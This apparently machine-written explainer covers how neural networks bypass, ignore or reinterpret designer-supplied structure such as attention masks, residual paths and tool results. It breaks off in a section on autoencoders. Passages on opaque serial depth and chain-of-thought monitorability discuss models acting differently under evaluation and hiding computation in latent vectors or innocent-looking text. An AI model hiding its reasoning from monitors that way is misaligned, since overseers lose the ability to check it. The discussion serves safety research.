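# When neural networks ignore the structure their designers supply and build their own

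## How designers build structure into a neural network, and what it means to ignore it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers (weights) that training adjusts. Designers also give it structure, such as a map of which parts may exchange information, a layer with named contents, a document to read or a calculator to call. Trained networks do not always use this structure. *When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model looking for the smallest squared distance between the origin and the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The model wrote and ran a short program that returned the correct value, 17, but it answered 18, which it had reached by its own reasoning.

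The tool result in that case is an example of supplied structure, which here means anything a designer adds to steer how a network processes information. Understanding how a network can ignore this structure requires a rough idea of how networks learn and how information moves inside them.

### Training, attention, residual connections and messages

Training usually starts from random weights. A program feeds in an example, compares the network's output with the desired one and expresses the error as a single number, the loss. Backpropagation calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and the program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) repeated this step 100,000 times to train the basic version of the first transformer, a translation model whose design underlies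 today's language models. The usual loss depends only on the output. Unless the designer adds another term, two sets of weights that produce the same outputs get the same loss, even if only one computes them the way the designer intended.

A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each position. Attention is the step in which positions exchange information. From each vector the network computes a query, a key and a value, all with learned weights. Multiplying one position's query with another position's key gives a score $s$. The softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to one, by giving position $i$ the share $e^{s_i}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$. Each position then receives the average of the values, weighted by those shares. In one line:

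$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

$Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values stacked into tables, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing so large that learning stalls. A transformer that generates text also needs a causal mask, which lets each position read only itself and earlier positions. Vaswani and colleagues implement it by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax.

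The transformer has a residual connection around every attention step, which adds a block's input to its output: $y = F(x) + x$. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced this form in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* because very deep image networks had been training worse than shallower ones. On a standard image test, their plain 34-layer network had an error of 28.5%, against 27.9% for 18 layers. With residual connections, the 34-layer error fell to 25.0%. They explain that if the best thing a block can do is nothing, training can push its weights toward zero, and the input then passes through unchanged. They also stress that the shortcut is never closed. A designer who puts a special module inside such a block therefore also gives the network a way to bypass it.

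Graph networks work on data that comes as nodes and edges, such as atoms and bonds. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, showed that at least eight earlier designs follow one scheme. In each round, node $v$ collects a message from every neighbour $w$, adds the messages up and updates its own state $h_v$:

$$m_v=\sum_{w\in N(v)}M(h_v,h_w,e_{vw}),\qquad h_v'=U(h_v,m_v)$$

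Here $N(v)$ is the set of neighbours, $e_{vw}$ describes the edge, $h_v'$ is the node's new state, and $M$ and $U$ are learned functions. After the last round, a readout function turns all the node states into a prediction. The update $U$ receives the node's own state separately from the message, so if the weights give the message no influence, the network still works but processes each atom individually and ignores the bonds.

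Attention belongs to the same family. *Hyperbolic Attention Networks* (2018) describes it as all-to-all message passing, in which every position is a neighbour of every other and learned scores set how much information passes along each edge. A trained network's learned routing is the set of paths along which it actually moves information, and these can differ considerably from the paths its designer laid out.

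### Kinds of supplied structure

It helps to sort supplied structure by where it sits:

- **Wiring** fixes which parts of the network can exchange information. Graph edges and attention masks belong here, and so does the weight sharing of a convolutional network, an image network that applies the same small filter at every location.
- **Named layers and modules** carry a designer's intention about content. One unit should stand for "wing colour", or one expert module should handle code and another French.
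- **Extra inputs** include retrieved documents and tool results, like the 17 above.
- **Labels on inputs** tell the network how to treat a stretch of input. A role tag, for instance, marks text as coming from the user or from a tool.

Designers can make a computation impossible only through the network's wiring, meaning which parts connect to which. A document or tag added to the input is just more numbers, and the weights determine how the network uses them, if at all. Naming a layer for a particular role constrains the network only to the extent that the wiring forces all information through that layer.

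*The FIL Hypothesis* (2026) describes another classification, from research on "informed machine learning", which lists four stages at which prior knowledge can enter: the training data, the set of functions a model can represent, the learning algorithm, and the choice of the final function. This suits knowledge supplied before or during training, but it has no obvious place for a tool result that arrives when the trained model is already in use. Neither classification specifies what a designer should supply. According to *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026), matching an architecture to a dataset still relies largely on trial and error, so some mismatch between structure and data is to be expected.

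### Hard constraints and soft priors

A hard constraint makes some computations impossible whatever the weights are, while a soft prior makes some easier or more likely, and learned weights can override it. The two can look almost identical when training starts.

Suppose a position attends to two tokens with equal scores, so each gets 50% of the attention. To discourage the second token, the designer adds a bias of −4 to its score. Its weight drops to $e^{-4}/(1+e^{-4})$, or 1.8%, and anyone inspecting the network at this point would conclude that it barely uses that token. If training then raises the token's score by 6, the token is ahead by 2 and its weight becomes $e^{2}/(1+e^{2})$, or 88%. A bias of minus infinity keeps the weight at 0 throughout training, because adding any finite number to minus infinity leaves it unchanged.

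*Mask2Cause* (Muhammad, Shivkant and Subramani, 2026) presents a working network built around a soft mask and designed to infer which of several time series influence which others. Each series becomes a token, and each ordered pair of series gets a learned gate $\hat A$ between 0 and 1. The network adds $\log(\hat A+\delta)$ to the attention score, which has the same effect as multiplying the attention weight by $\hat A+\delta$ and rescaling. The small positive $\delta$ is there for numerical stability, and it keeps the bias finite, so even a gate of exactly zero doesn't block attention completely.

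In practice the trained gates stay well above zero. On Lorenz-96, a simulated system that behaves somewhat like the atmosphere, pairs of variables with no true causal link had an average gate of 0.164, against 0.514 for pairs with one. On a simpler linear benchmark the averages were 0.208 and 0.491. That separation is enough for the method to recover nearly or entirely correct graphs on these benchmarks, but only after it applies a threshold that turns low gates into missing edges. A gate of 0.164 amounts to a bias of about −1.8, which a modest rise in the learned score would cancel, so a missing edge in the published graph doesn't prove that no information passes between the two variables.

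Many researchers prefer soft priors on purpose. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that hard restrictions are unnecessary and arguably undesirable, because real data may obey a symmetry only roughly. Wilson's recipe is a flexible model with a training loss of the form

$$\text{loss}=\text{data fit}+\text{complexity penalty}$$

One could soften a convolutional network in this way by starting with a fully connected network and penalising every weight that a convolutional network lacks and every difference between weights that it would share. The network can still depart from the convolutional pattern if doing so improves its fit to the data enough to outweigh the penalty. *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity* (2026) makes the same distinction between restricting what a model can represent and steering how it trains, and counts skip connections, which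 include residual connections, among the soft devices.

Wilson also warns that a constraint that is hard on paper may not be hard in the arithmetic the computer performs. When an image is shifted, a convolutional network's response should shift by the same amount. In practice, aliasing, a distortion caused by sampling a signal too coarsely, breaks this symmetry. Trained vision transformers can end up obeying it more closely than convolutional networks do, even though nobody built it into them.

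Some scholars doubt the distinction altogether. The linguists Rawski and Heinz point out that every learner has a hard limit, since it can represent only a fixed class of computable functions. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) replies that for large networks, this limit matters less than soft preferences among the functions they can represent. Both points can be true, but for a claim about ignored structure, it is more useful to ask the narrower question of whether any setting of the weights can perform the particular computation.

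Soft priors also differ in how well they survive training. Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Making Transformers Logical*, using tasks small enough to check by hand. In one, the network must output the product of two inputs, each either 1 or −1, but never sees the case where both are −1 during training. The simpler formula $x_0+x_1-1$ gives the correct answer in the other three cases, but gives −3 instead of 1 in the unseen case. The team supplied a helpful attention pattern either through the starting values of the query and key weights or as a learnable mask added to the attention scores. Every version scored 100% on the cases seen in training. On the unseen case, the networks with the mask scored 100% in all five runs, while those with structured starting weights scored 0%, the same as an ordinary transformer.

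The attention maps are consistent with that result, since the pattern in the starting weights faded while the mask kept its shape. Random masks and all-zero masks of the same size also scored 0%, so the extra parameters can't be the explanation. The mask was still a soft prior, because training could change it. Its designers also knew the right pattern in advance, which Ma and colleagues acknowledge is much less realistic for language than for logic puzzles.

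### What "ignoring" can mean

A network can ignore its structure in several different ways. For example, a network that diagnoses X-rays might have a layer with one unit for "fracture" and another for "fluid", and its designers expect the diagnosis to depend on those units.

The layer is *unused* if changing its values does not change the diagnosis. It is *bypassed* if the network reaches the diagnosis by a path that does not depend on the layer, such as a residual connection that carries the image past it. In the opening case, the bypass was the model's own reasoning. A bypassed layer often looks unused, but the remedy differs. Closing the other path may force the network to use the layer, but a layer whose contents are irrelevant to the diagnosis will stay unused or make the results worse.

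The layer may also be *used with another meaning*. In this case, the diagnosis depends on the "fracture" unit, but training has made that unit track which hospital's scanner took the picture. Removing the layer would make the diagnosis worse, so a designer who checked only for that would wrongly conclude that the layer works as intended. Finally, the layer may be *leaking*. The "fracture" unit then does indicate fractures, but the later decimals of its value also carry other information about the patient. These outcomes can occur together, so a layer that leaks in one respect may be bypassed in another.

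Information can leak around a closed gate. In a network with two or more attention layers, it can move from series A into series B's token in one layer and from there into series C's token in the next, even though the gate from A to C is shut. Muhammad and colleagues checked whether this happens in their network on Lorenz-96 by removing one true direct link into each of the ten series and leaving the detours open. In one setting the prediction error rose from 0.029 to 0.077, so the detours were clearly a poor substitute for the direct links. But the team did not compare this with a network in which the detours were also closed, so the experiment does not measure how much information passed through them.

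### Redundancy

Often a network ignores structure because the structure adds no information beyond the ordinary input. Let $Y$ be the thing to predict, $X$ the ordinary input and $Z$ the supplied structure. The conditional mutual information $I(Y;Z\mid X)$ measures how much $Z$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$ once $X$ is known. When it is zero, $Z$ is redundant. Manir and Oates (2026) apply this to graphs in *ASEHybrid*. If the edges carry no information about the labels beyond what the node features contain, access to the graph cannot improve the best possible prediction. In their experiments, methods that exploit the graph's shape helped on datasets where the graph added such information and made no meaningful difference where simple baselines were already strong.

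In the simplest case, one series copies another. Muhammad and colleagues describe a series Z that repeats X one step later, and a series Y that follows Z with some noise. A network can predict Y from Z, following the true causal chain, or directly from X by looking one step further back. Both give the same loss, so training doesn't favor the path the designer intended. Muhammad and colleagues also use an exact identity for time series, which applies when the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true outcome. Adding a source's history then lowers the best achievable loss by exactly the amount of information the history adds. A history that adds no information doesn't lower that loss, so training doesn't push the network to use it.

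Structure can add information without improving accuracy. For example, if $X$ alone makes a diagnosis 70% likely, and $Z$ moves that to 60% or 80%, the best guess stays the same even though the probabilities have improved.

Structure that an ideal predictor could compute from its other inputs can still help a real network, because it can spare the network a computation that it would struggle to learn. Gilmer and colleagues trained networks on about 130,000 small molecules whose atom positions came from a quantum-mechanical calculation. An ideal predictor should gain little from those positions, because it could in principle redo the calculation from the list of atoms and bonds. Yet with the positions, their best network predicted 11 of 13 properties to within the accuracy chemists want, while without them their networks managed 5.

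A structure is known to be redundant only for the data on which someone has shown it to be. In the two-input puzzle of Ma and colleagues, the mask was the same for every example, so it carried no information about any of them. Ignoring the pattern did no harm on the training cases but led to failure on the one left out.

### Finding out, and why it matters for safety

Researchers use several kinds of evidence to study what a network does with its structure, and each measures something different. Proofs establish what no setting of the weights can do, or where training leads under stated assumptions. In a replacement test, researchers swap the structure for a random or trivial one. Retesting the same network then measures how much that network relies on the structure, while retraining measures whether a network needs it. Removal tests take the structure away, in one step or gradually. *Topology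 Only Pre-Training* (2023) proposes adding noise to a graph's features or edges and comparing which hurts performance more, with the caveat that damaging either also destroys information that only the two together provide. Leak tests look for information in a channel that should not carry it. An intervention overwrites an internal value and checks whether the output changes accordingly. Conflict tests give a model a document or tool result that contradicts its own reasoning or its parametric knowledge, meaning what it can recall from its weights without a source, and record which one the model follows. Measurements of attention weights or of the choice of expert module show what a trained network does as it runs, but do not by themselves establish that the output depends on that activity.

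Whether a network can ignore its designed structure matters most where people hope that architecture can make a system safe. Behavioural tests cover only the situations that someone thought to try, and according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can now distinguish an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour accordingly. A hard constraint would hold whatever weights training produced. If no path leads from a secret to the output, for example, the model cannot reveal the secret. A soft prior offers no such assurance, even if the model followed it during testing.

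## Proofs about what a mask or wiring pattern rules out

A network cannot learn to ignore a hard mask, because a score of minus infinity keeps the attention weight at zero throughout training. When a network stacks many attention steps, it is harder to tell what the mask rules out, because information that cannot pass directly between two positions may still get there indirectly.

### Following information through stacked layers

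If token B may read token A, and token C may read B but not A, information from A can still reach C in two layers through B's vector. For example, A could be a confidential record, B a summary and C the start of a reply.

Li and Guo (2026), in *Hasse Diagrams for Attention*, turn this kind of tracing into a calculation. Draw up a table with a row for every reading position and a column for every source, and enter a 1 where the reader can draw on the source. The diagonal contains only ones, because the residual connection carries each position's own vector forward. For the three tokens, the tables for one layer and for two layers are

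$$R_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&1&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad R_2=R_1\times R_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\1&1&0\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The multiplication is Boolean, so an entry becomes 1 if at least one intermediate position links the source to the reader. The new 1 in the bottom left corner is the detour from A to C. Because the diagonal entries are 1, an extra layer never turns a 1 back into a 0. The table is finite, so at some depth it stops changing, and Li and Guo prove that further layers then add no new paths. The transformer's other components, the feed-forward and normalisation layers, work on one position at a time, so they do not change the table.

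The final table always describes a transitive relation, meaning that if C can draw on B, and B on A, then C can draw on A. Designers can therefore check whether the mask's one-layer relation is already transitive. If it is, the final table is the same as the first one, and every exclusion holds at any depth. The causal mask is transitive because any token that comes before an earlier token is itself earlier, so no chain of backward-looking steps can end at a later token.

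A sliding-window mask lets each position read only itself and a fixed number of tokens just before it, which saves computation on long texts. It does not rule out longer connections, because with a window of $w$ tokens, every layer can carry information $w-1$ positions further. A window of 4 keeps token 100 from reading token 1 in any single layer, but 33 layers connect them. If the number of layers is fixed, text beyond a certain distance cannot affect the output. In *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers*, Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud (2026) prove that a network with the narrowest window can recognise only patterns determined by a fixed number of symbols at the end of the text, however long the text is.

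Masks that allow attention in both directions need particular care. If two records can't attend to each other but both exchange information with a shared summary token, information can pass between them in either direction over two layers. When a model uses different masks in different layers, finding these indirect paths requires multiplying the masks' tables together, because no single mask shows them.

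A 0 in the final table guarantees that no information can pass, whatever the weights, while a 1 means only that a path exists. After training, that path may carry nothing useful. In the time-series network described earlier, for instance, indirect paths existed but were poor substitutes for the direct links.

### A task that the causal mask puts out of reach

Because the causal mask's exclusions are permanent, one can prove that some tasks are impossible under it. *The Impossibility of Inverse Permutation Learning in Transformer Models* (Alur, Hays and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that receives a shuffled list and a description of the shuffle, and must restore the original order. Language models often change their answer to a multiple-choice question when the options appear in a different order, and a model that first put the options into a standard order would avoid this.

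The task itself needs only one matrix multiplication. Let $Y$ be the original list with one item per row, $P$ the table of zeros and ones that describes the shuffle, and $Y_P=PY$ the shuffled list. Then

$$Y=P^{\top}Y_P$$

Alur and colleagues prove that a causally masked transformer built only from attention layers cannot undo a shuffle for every list within the positions of its input. For any depth, any weights and any shuffle that moves at least one item, the network fails to restore at least one list.

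A two-item list shows why. The input has four positions, two for the rows of $P$ and two for the shuffled list, "B, A". The restored list, "A, B", must occupy two consecutive positions, so A must appear at the third position or earlier. But the input contains A only at the fourth position, and in every layer the causal mask blocks attention from the third position to the fourth. Replacing A with another item therefore changes nothing at the position where A should appear. The same argument applies to longer lists, because any shuffle that changes the order moves at least one item to a later position.

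To test this, Alur and colleagues trained two versions of a two-layer network on lists of ten items, each a row of ten random zeros and ones. The versions had the same random seed and differed only in that one had a causal mask. After 65,536 training steps, the masked network had a mean squared error of about 2.5, the same as random guessing, while the unmasked one reached 0.00015. The team had also built an unmasked solution by hand. Its first layer copies the rows of $P$ next to the shuffled items, and its second layer uses those copies as its attention pattern, which amounts to multiplying by $P^{\top}$. The trained network learned a different solution that works equally well.

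The proof leaves out feed-forward layers, which real transformers have, but by Li and Guo's accounting these layers do not carry information from the fourth position to the third. The result does depend on where the answer has to appear. Alur and colleagues show that adding blank scratch tokens after the list, one per item, makes the task solvable with two masked layers. The scratch tokens come last, so they can attend to the whole list. A chatbot also has such positions, because it writes its answer after the question, so the theorem does not show that chatbots cannot sort a list. Alur and colleagues suggest that these extra positions may partly explain why "thinking" tokens can help a model even when their content is meaningless.

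### What the mask gives away

A causal mask also supplies information about position that nobody put there on purpose. Attention without a mask does not depend on token order, because a weighted average is the same whatever the order of its terms. Designers therefore usually add positional encodings, which are numbers that mark each token's position. But under a causal mask, position 2 averages over two tokens and position 10 over ten, so the average can reveal the position.

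Suppose the first token carries the value 1, all the others carry 0, and every score is equal. Position $t$ then receives

$$\frac{1+0+\dots+0}{t}=\frac{1}{t}$$

so position 4 holds 0.25 and position 5 holds 0.2. Later layers can work out $t$ from that. The purpose of the mask is to hide later tokens, so this is a harmless case of leakage.

The order of the other tokens also affects the output, but only from the second layer on. *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (Irie, 2025) compares the inputs (a, b, c) and (b, a, c). In the first layer, the last position averages over the same three tokens in both cases, so it gives the same result. But the first position attends only to a in one case and only to b in the other. In the second layer, the last position attends to these updated vectors, which differ between the two inputs, so its output can differ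 too. Irie and others had already trained language models of 12, 24 and 42 layers without positional encodings in 2019, and later teams rediscovered the effect. Comparisons differ on whether removing the encodings makes such models slightly better or slightly worse.

The value $1/t$ is exact in theory, but computers store numbers with limited precision. In a format with eight significant binary digits, adding 1 to 256 gives 256 again, so a running count would stop there and all later positions would look alike. Nowak and colleagues use this kind of rounding to prove a general limit. A causally masked transformer with fixed precision and no positional encodings, whatever its depth or width, cannot determine for texts of every length whether a symbol occurs an even or an odd number of times. If the same input keeps arriving, the internal state of each attention head eventually stops changing,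 whereas tracking even and odd requires a state that keeps alternating. The proof assumes that the computer adds the terms from left to right. It doesn't apply to models with positional encodings, where the same symbol enters as a different input at each position.

Researchers disagree about how trained networks store position when nobody supplies it. In 2023 Chi and colleagues proposed that position can be recovered from the spread of the numbers in each vector, which shrinks as attention averages over more tokens. Zuo, Guerzhoy and Guerzhoy (2025), in *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings*, propose instead that position is stored in how similar the vectors are to each other. Positions 10 and 11 average over almost the same tokens, so their vectors should be more alike than those of positions 10 and 20.

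Zuo and colleagues measured how often a token's vector is more similar to that of the nearer of two earlier tokens, where chance is 0.5. The score was close to 0.5 before any attention and usually above 0.8 after one layer, even in untrained networks. They then trained six-layer networks on four tasks that depend on position, such as reversing a string of digits. In the last layer, similarity still scored between 0.76 and 0.85, but the spread of the numbers scored between 0.43 and 0.85, so it no longer reflected token order on some tasks. A separate small network could not recover positions perfectly from either signal, although the transformers could solve position-dependent tasks without error. Zuo and colleagues conclude that the two accounts probably don't fully explain the ability.

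Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, credit the mask with much less. They prove that in attention-only networks without residual connections, the influence of the first token grows with depth until it dominates. With equal scores and three tokens, each contributes a third to the last position after one layer. After two layers, the first token's share is

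$$\tfrac13\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13\right)=\tfrac{11}{18}\approx 61\%$$

because the second and third positions now pass on what they took from it. A sliding window slows this drift toward the first token but does not prevent it. Depth also changes the effect of a soft preference for nearby tokens. If every layer reduces attention by a factor of $e^{-m}$ per position of distance, the most influential token after $t$ layers lies roughly $t/(e^m-1)$ positions back. For $m=0.1$ and 30 layers, that is about 285 positions.

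Wu and colleagues then trained two-layer networks on a retrieval task in which the relevant item was always either the first or the last of eight. Networks with positional encodings learned to favor both positions, while those with only a causal mask learned to favor only the first. This contradicts a hypothesis that the mask can replace positional encodings, since encodings would let a network learn to favor any position.

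These findings can be reconciled. The six-layer networks of Zuo and colleagues mostly reversed strings of up to 16 digits with more than 90% accuracy, which a preference for the beginning could not achieve alone. In the task of Wu and colleagues, position was only a statistical hint, and the networks had just two layers to make use of it. Positional information seems to be available, but training does not always produce networks that use it fully. Leaving out positional encodings doesn't make a causal model with two or more layers treat its input as an unordered set.

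### Opaque serial depth

Wiring limits the length of a computation as well as its reach. A transformer that generates text runs once for every token. Information moves up through the layers and from earlier positions to later ones, and it can return to a lower layer only as a written token, which becomes input for the next run. Any long chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the chain of thought, which is text that the model writes before its answer and that people can read.

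In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind make this argument quantitative by defining opaque serial depth, the longest chain of dependent steps that a model can compute between two points that people can read. They borrow a measure from complexity theory instead of counting layers, because there is no settled definition of a layer.

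They describe the network as a circuit of simple operations, or gates. A gate either combines two numbers, by addition, multiplication or taking the larger one, or applies a reasonably smooth function to one number. The depth of a circuit is the longest path from an input to an output, and operations that run side by side count only once. Different circuits can compute the same function $f$, so the definition takes the shallowest:

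$$\mathrm{Depth}(f)=\min_{C}\;\max_{\text{paths } p \text{ in } C}\mathrm{length}(p)$$

Here $C$ ranges over circuits that compute $f$ and whose size grows at most polynomially with the number of weights. Without the size limit, every function would look shallow, because a shallow circuit could store all possible answers in an enormous lookup table.

The next step is to mark the readable nodes, which in an ordinary language model are the prompt tokens and every token the model writes. For each readable node, one finds the depth of the computation that leads to it from other readable nodes. The largest of these depths is the opaque serial depth.

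Finding the shallowest circuit that computes a function is usually intractable, but any circuit that computes it gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues demonstrate this with a small network of one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output. Each hidden unit replaces a negative result with zero as its last step. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because two pairs can be added at the same time, and adding $n$ numbers generally takes $\lceil\log_2 n\rceil$ steps.

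- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by its weights (1 step) and applies the function (1 step), which makes 2.
- The second multiplies (1), adds four products (2) and applies the function (1), which makes 4.
- The output multiplies (1) and adds four products (2), which makes 3.

The depth is therefore at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

The same method applied to four of Google's Gemma 3 language models gives bounds from 4,490 steps for the smallest to 11,662 for the largest, at the longest text each model accepts. For the smallest model the bound is $4370+8\log_2 T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens, so doubling the length of the text adds only eight steps.

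Other designs can raise the bound much faster. In the following table, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ the length of the vectors and $K$ the number of latent reasoning steps. The last column leaves out constant factors.

| Design | Longest path without readable text | Growth of the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | One run through the layers | $L(\log T+\log D)$ |
| Recurrent layers | Up through the layers and along the whole text | $(L+T)\log D$ |
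| Latent reasoning | All runs between question and answer | $L K(\log T+\log D)$ |
| Black-box memory | Every earlier run that contributed to the memory | No bound in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

A recurrent layer passes an unreadable state from each token to the next, so the chain can grow with the length of the text. In latent reasoning, the model feeds its final vector back in as the next input instead of writing a word. A thousand of these latent tokens make the bound about a thousand times larger. A black-box memory stores vectors from one conversation for use in later ones. Each time the model reads from the memory, computes something and writes the result back, the chain behind the stored item gets longer.

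All these figures are upper bounds on what a design permits. A model with a bound of 11,662 may use only a small part of it. Experiments that overwrite latent tokens can test whether trained models use them at all. The bounds also don't show how many steps a particular plan or deception would require.

### Who decides what counts as readable

The figures depend heavily on conventions. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give a more detailed version, which they developed at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and first presented on its blog in September 2026. Their gates may compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, so several simple operations can merge into one step. For the smallest Gemma 3 model they count 73 steps in each of its 22 sliding-window layers, 79 in each of its 4 layers with full attention, and 32 for choosing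 the next token:

$$22\times 73+4\times 79+32=1{,}954$$

This is less than half the earlier bound of 4,490 for the same model, so a single figure means little by itself. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a publicly known model's depth, with both depths calculated the same way.

The paper's main contribution is a rule for what counts as readable. Pre-training must have first taught the model to produce human-understandable material at the point in question, which can include prose, code or images. Practically all the tokens the model can produce there must have got their meaning from that training. Developers must not have changed the model to treat the tokens as some other kind of data, such as an encoding of its internal vectors.

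Developers can apply this rule before they train a model, as Sheffield and colleagues wanted. However, the rule still counts a chain of thought as readable if later training turns it into gibberish. The researchers accept this limitation because legibility is hard to measure and they expect it to be easier to preserve in models that have to reason through text.

Using this rule, they found no open-weight model that reasons in text and has a depth above 17,000. Depth has grown only as about the fourth root of the number of weights active per token. Looping through the same layers several times before writing a token multiplies the depth by the number of loops. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of the company's current models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

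The measure can also mislead. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, has an unusually high figure mainly because each layer runs two normalisation routines that repeat a simple calculation. Each routine takes 100 steps, so together they add 2 × 100 × 61 = 12,200 steps across the model's 61 layers. Little reasoning could be hidden in these routines, because each handles only 16 numbers and has no learned weights. Sheffield and colleagues treat this as a flaw in their definition and suggest making exceptions or giving more weight to paths that involve more computation.

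For DiffusionGemma, another Google model, the bound depends heavily on whether the states between steps are readable. The model starts with a block of random tokens and refines them together over up to 48 steps. Between steps it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends the likely tokens there. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated the bound both ways in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* It is 608,016 if the states are unreadable, which is 28.6 times the 21,235 for Gemma 4, the corresponding ordinary model. If they are readable, it falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times Gemma 4's. The larger figure assumes all 48 steps, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16.

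Engels and colleagues tested whether the smaller figure is justified. They reduced each blended vector to either its eight most likely tokens or only those with a probability above 3%, and neither change affected performance on coding, mathematics and science tests. With the probability threshold, most of the remaining tokens were guesses at the final word at that position or a nearby one. When eight were always kept, many looked arbitrary, because the model often gave one token so much of the probability that the other seven hardly mattered.

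This is good evidence that the model, as trained, does not need the unreadable part of its vectors for such tests, but it isn't a guarantee about the architecture. Engels and colleagues warn that the result relies on design choices that keep the vectors close to ordinary tokens, and that heavy reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results, could make the vectors more opaque. Sheffield and colleagues classify DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model and doubt that tools for interpreting vectors can fully replace readable text. Their stricter classification seems right for a safety guarantee, because future training could still teach the model to use the path through the vectors.

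### Ceilings without a written chain

Depth limits become more concrete when they apply to a particular task. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, published such results in September 2026. They start from the known fact that one run of a transformer is a shallow circuit, meaning that its depth does not grow with the length of the input. (Their gates can take any number of inputs, so adding many numbers no longer costs extra depth.) The ceiling of a task is the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach on it:

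$$\text{ceiling}=\sup_{C\ \text{shallow}}\Pr\left[C(x)=y(x)\right]$$

where $x$ is a random input and $y(x)$ the correct answer. A model that runs only a fixed number of times is still shallow, so it cannot beat the ceiling. A chain of thought can, because its length can grow with the problem.

Suppose a model solves 95% of a set of problems with its chain, and the ceiling is 60%. If someone replaces the finished chain with filler or a copy of the question, accuracy falls to 60% or lower, however the model was trained. A shallow program also can't closely imitate the model's chains. On a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, the distribution of its chains differs from the model's by at least 0.35, the gap between the two accuracies. The third theorem shows that a shallow circuit can read the answer from the finished chain as accurately as the model does, so all the long serial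 work is done by the time the chain is finished.

He and colleagues tested the predictions on a task where the input is a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, drawn from a set of 60 rearrangements, and the answer is the single rearrangement that results from applying them in order. Earlier theory shows that, for long sequences, a shallow circuit can do no better than guessing, which succeeds one time in 60. Small transformers that wrote down the running result after each step solved the task at every length tested, from 8 to 128. When the researchers erased these running results, accuracy dropped to the level of guessing.

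Transformers trained to answer without a chain of thought did well on short sequences, and those with more layers handled longer ones before failing. The proven limits describe what happens as inputs grow without bound, so a deep enough model may not need a chain of thought for a problem of fixed, moderate size.

He and colleagues also erased the chains of open-weight reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME, and accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Nobody knows the ceilings of these problem sets, so the drop shows only how much those models relied on their chains, and another model might rely on them less. The theory also has a gap, because the claim that some problems solvable in a reasonable time are beyond shallow circuits rests on widely believed conjectures, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note.

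The theorems of He and colleagues apply to the chain whether or not people can understand it. On the mathematics problems, shuffling the sentences of a chain did no harm, while shuffling its individual tokens was as damaging as erasing it. The models therefore needed something in the content of the sentences, but this doesn't show that they used the words in their usual sense. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point to research showing that a transformer could in principle hide a computation undetectably in ordinary-looking text. Its opaque serial depth would stay the same, because the definition counts every written token as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues trust the text because models learn to write by imitating people, which gives words their human meaning, but they expect this reason to weaken if training for problem-solving grows much heavier.

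Sheffield and colleagues discuss a stricter test, in which a second system rewrites the model's reasoning after every step and keeps only what a human reader would take from it. If the model still performs as well, it probably does not depend on a hidden code. Rewriting this often would take a lot of computation in everyday use. Occasional rewriting would not rule out hidden calculations, because the model could complete one between two rewrites and then state the result in plain words.

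## Proofs about why training leaves structure unused or gives it another meaning

A mask makes some computations impossible, and training determines which of the remaining ones a network learns. Researchers have proved results about this for three kinds of structure that a network can ignore or use differently than intended: a compressed code inside an image generator, a logical rule with named concepts, and a graph.

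### A code that costs more than it saves

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a model that learns to generate data, such as images, from an internal code $z$. An encoder turns an image $x$ into a probability distribution over codes, $q(z\mid x)$. A decoder takes a code drawn from that distribution and assigns a probability $p(x\mid z)$ to the image. Designers hope that $z$ will capture the essentials, such as which objects the image shows. Training maximises

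$$\mathcal L(x)=\mathbb E_{q(z\mid x)}\left[\log p(x\mid z)\right]-\mathrm{KL}\left(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

The first term, reconstruction, measures how much probability the decoder gives to the original image. The second term is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the prior $p(z)$, which is the same for every image. If the encoder outputs the prior for every image, the penalty is zero and the code carries no information about the image.

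In 2015 Bowman and colleagues found that a model usually ignores its latent code $z$ when it has a strong autoregressive decoder, which predicts each piece of the data from all the earlier pieces. Researchers call this posterior collapse. Many blamed the early phase of training, when $z$ is still uninformative and ignoring it is the easiest way to avoid the penalty. In *Variational Lossy Autoencoder* (2016), Chen, Kingma and colleagues argued that the code would usually collapse even if training found the best possible weights.

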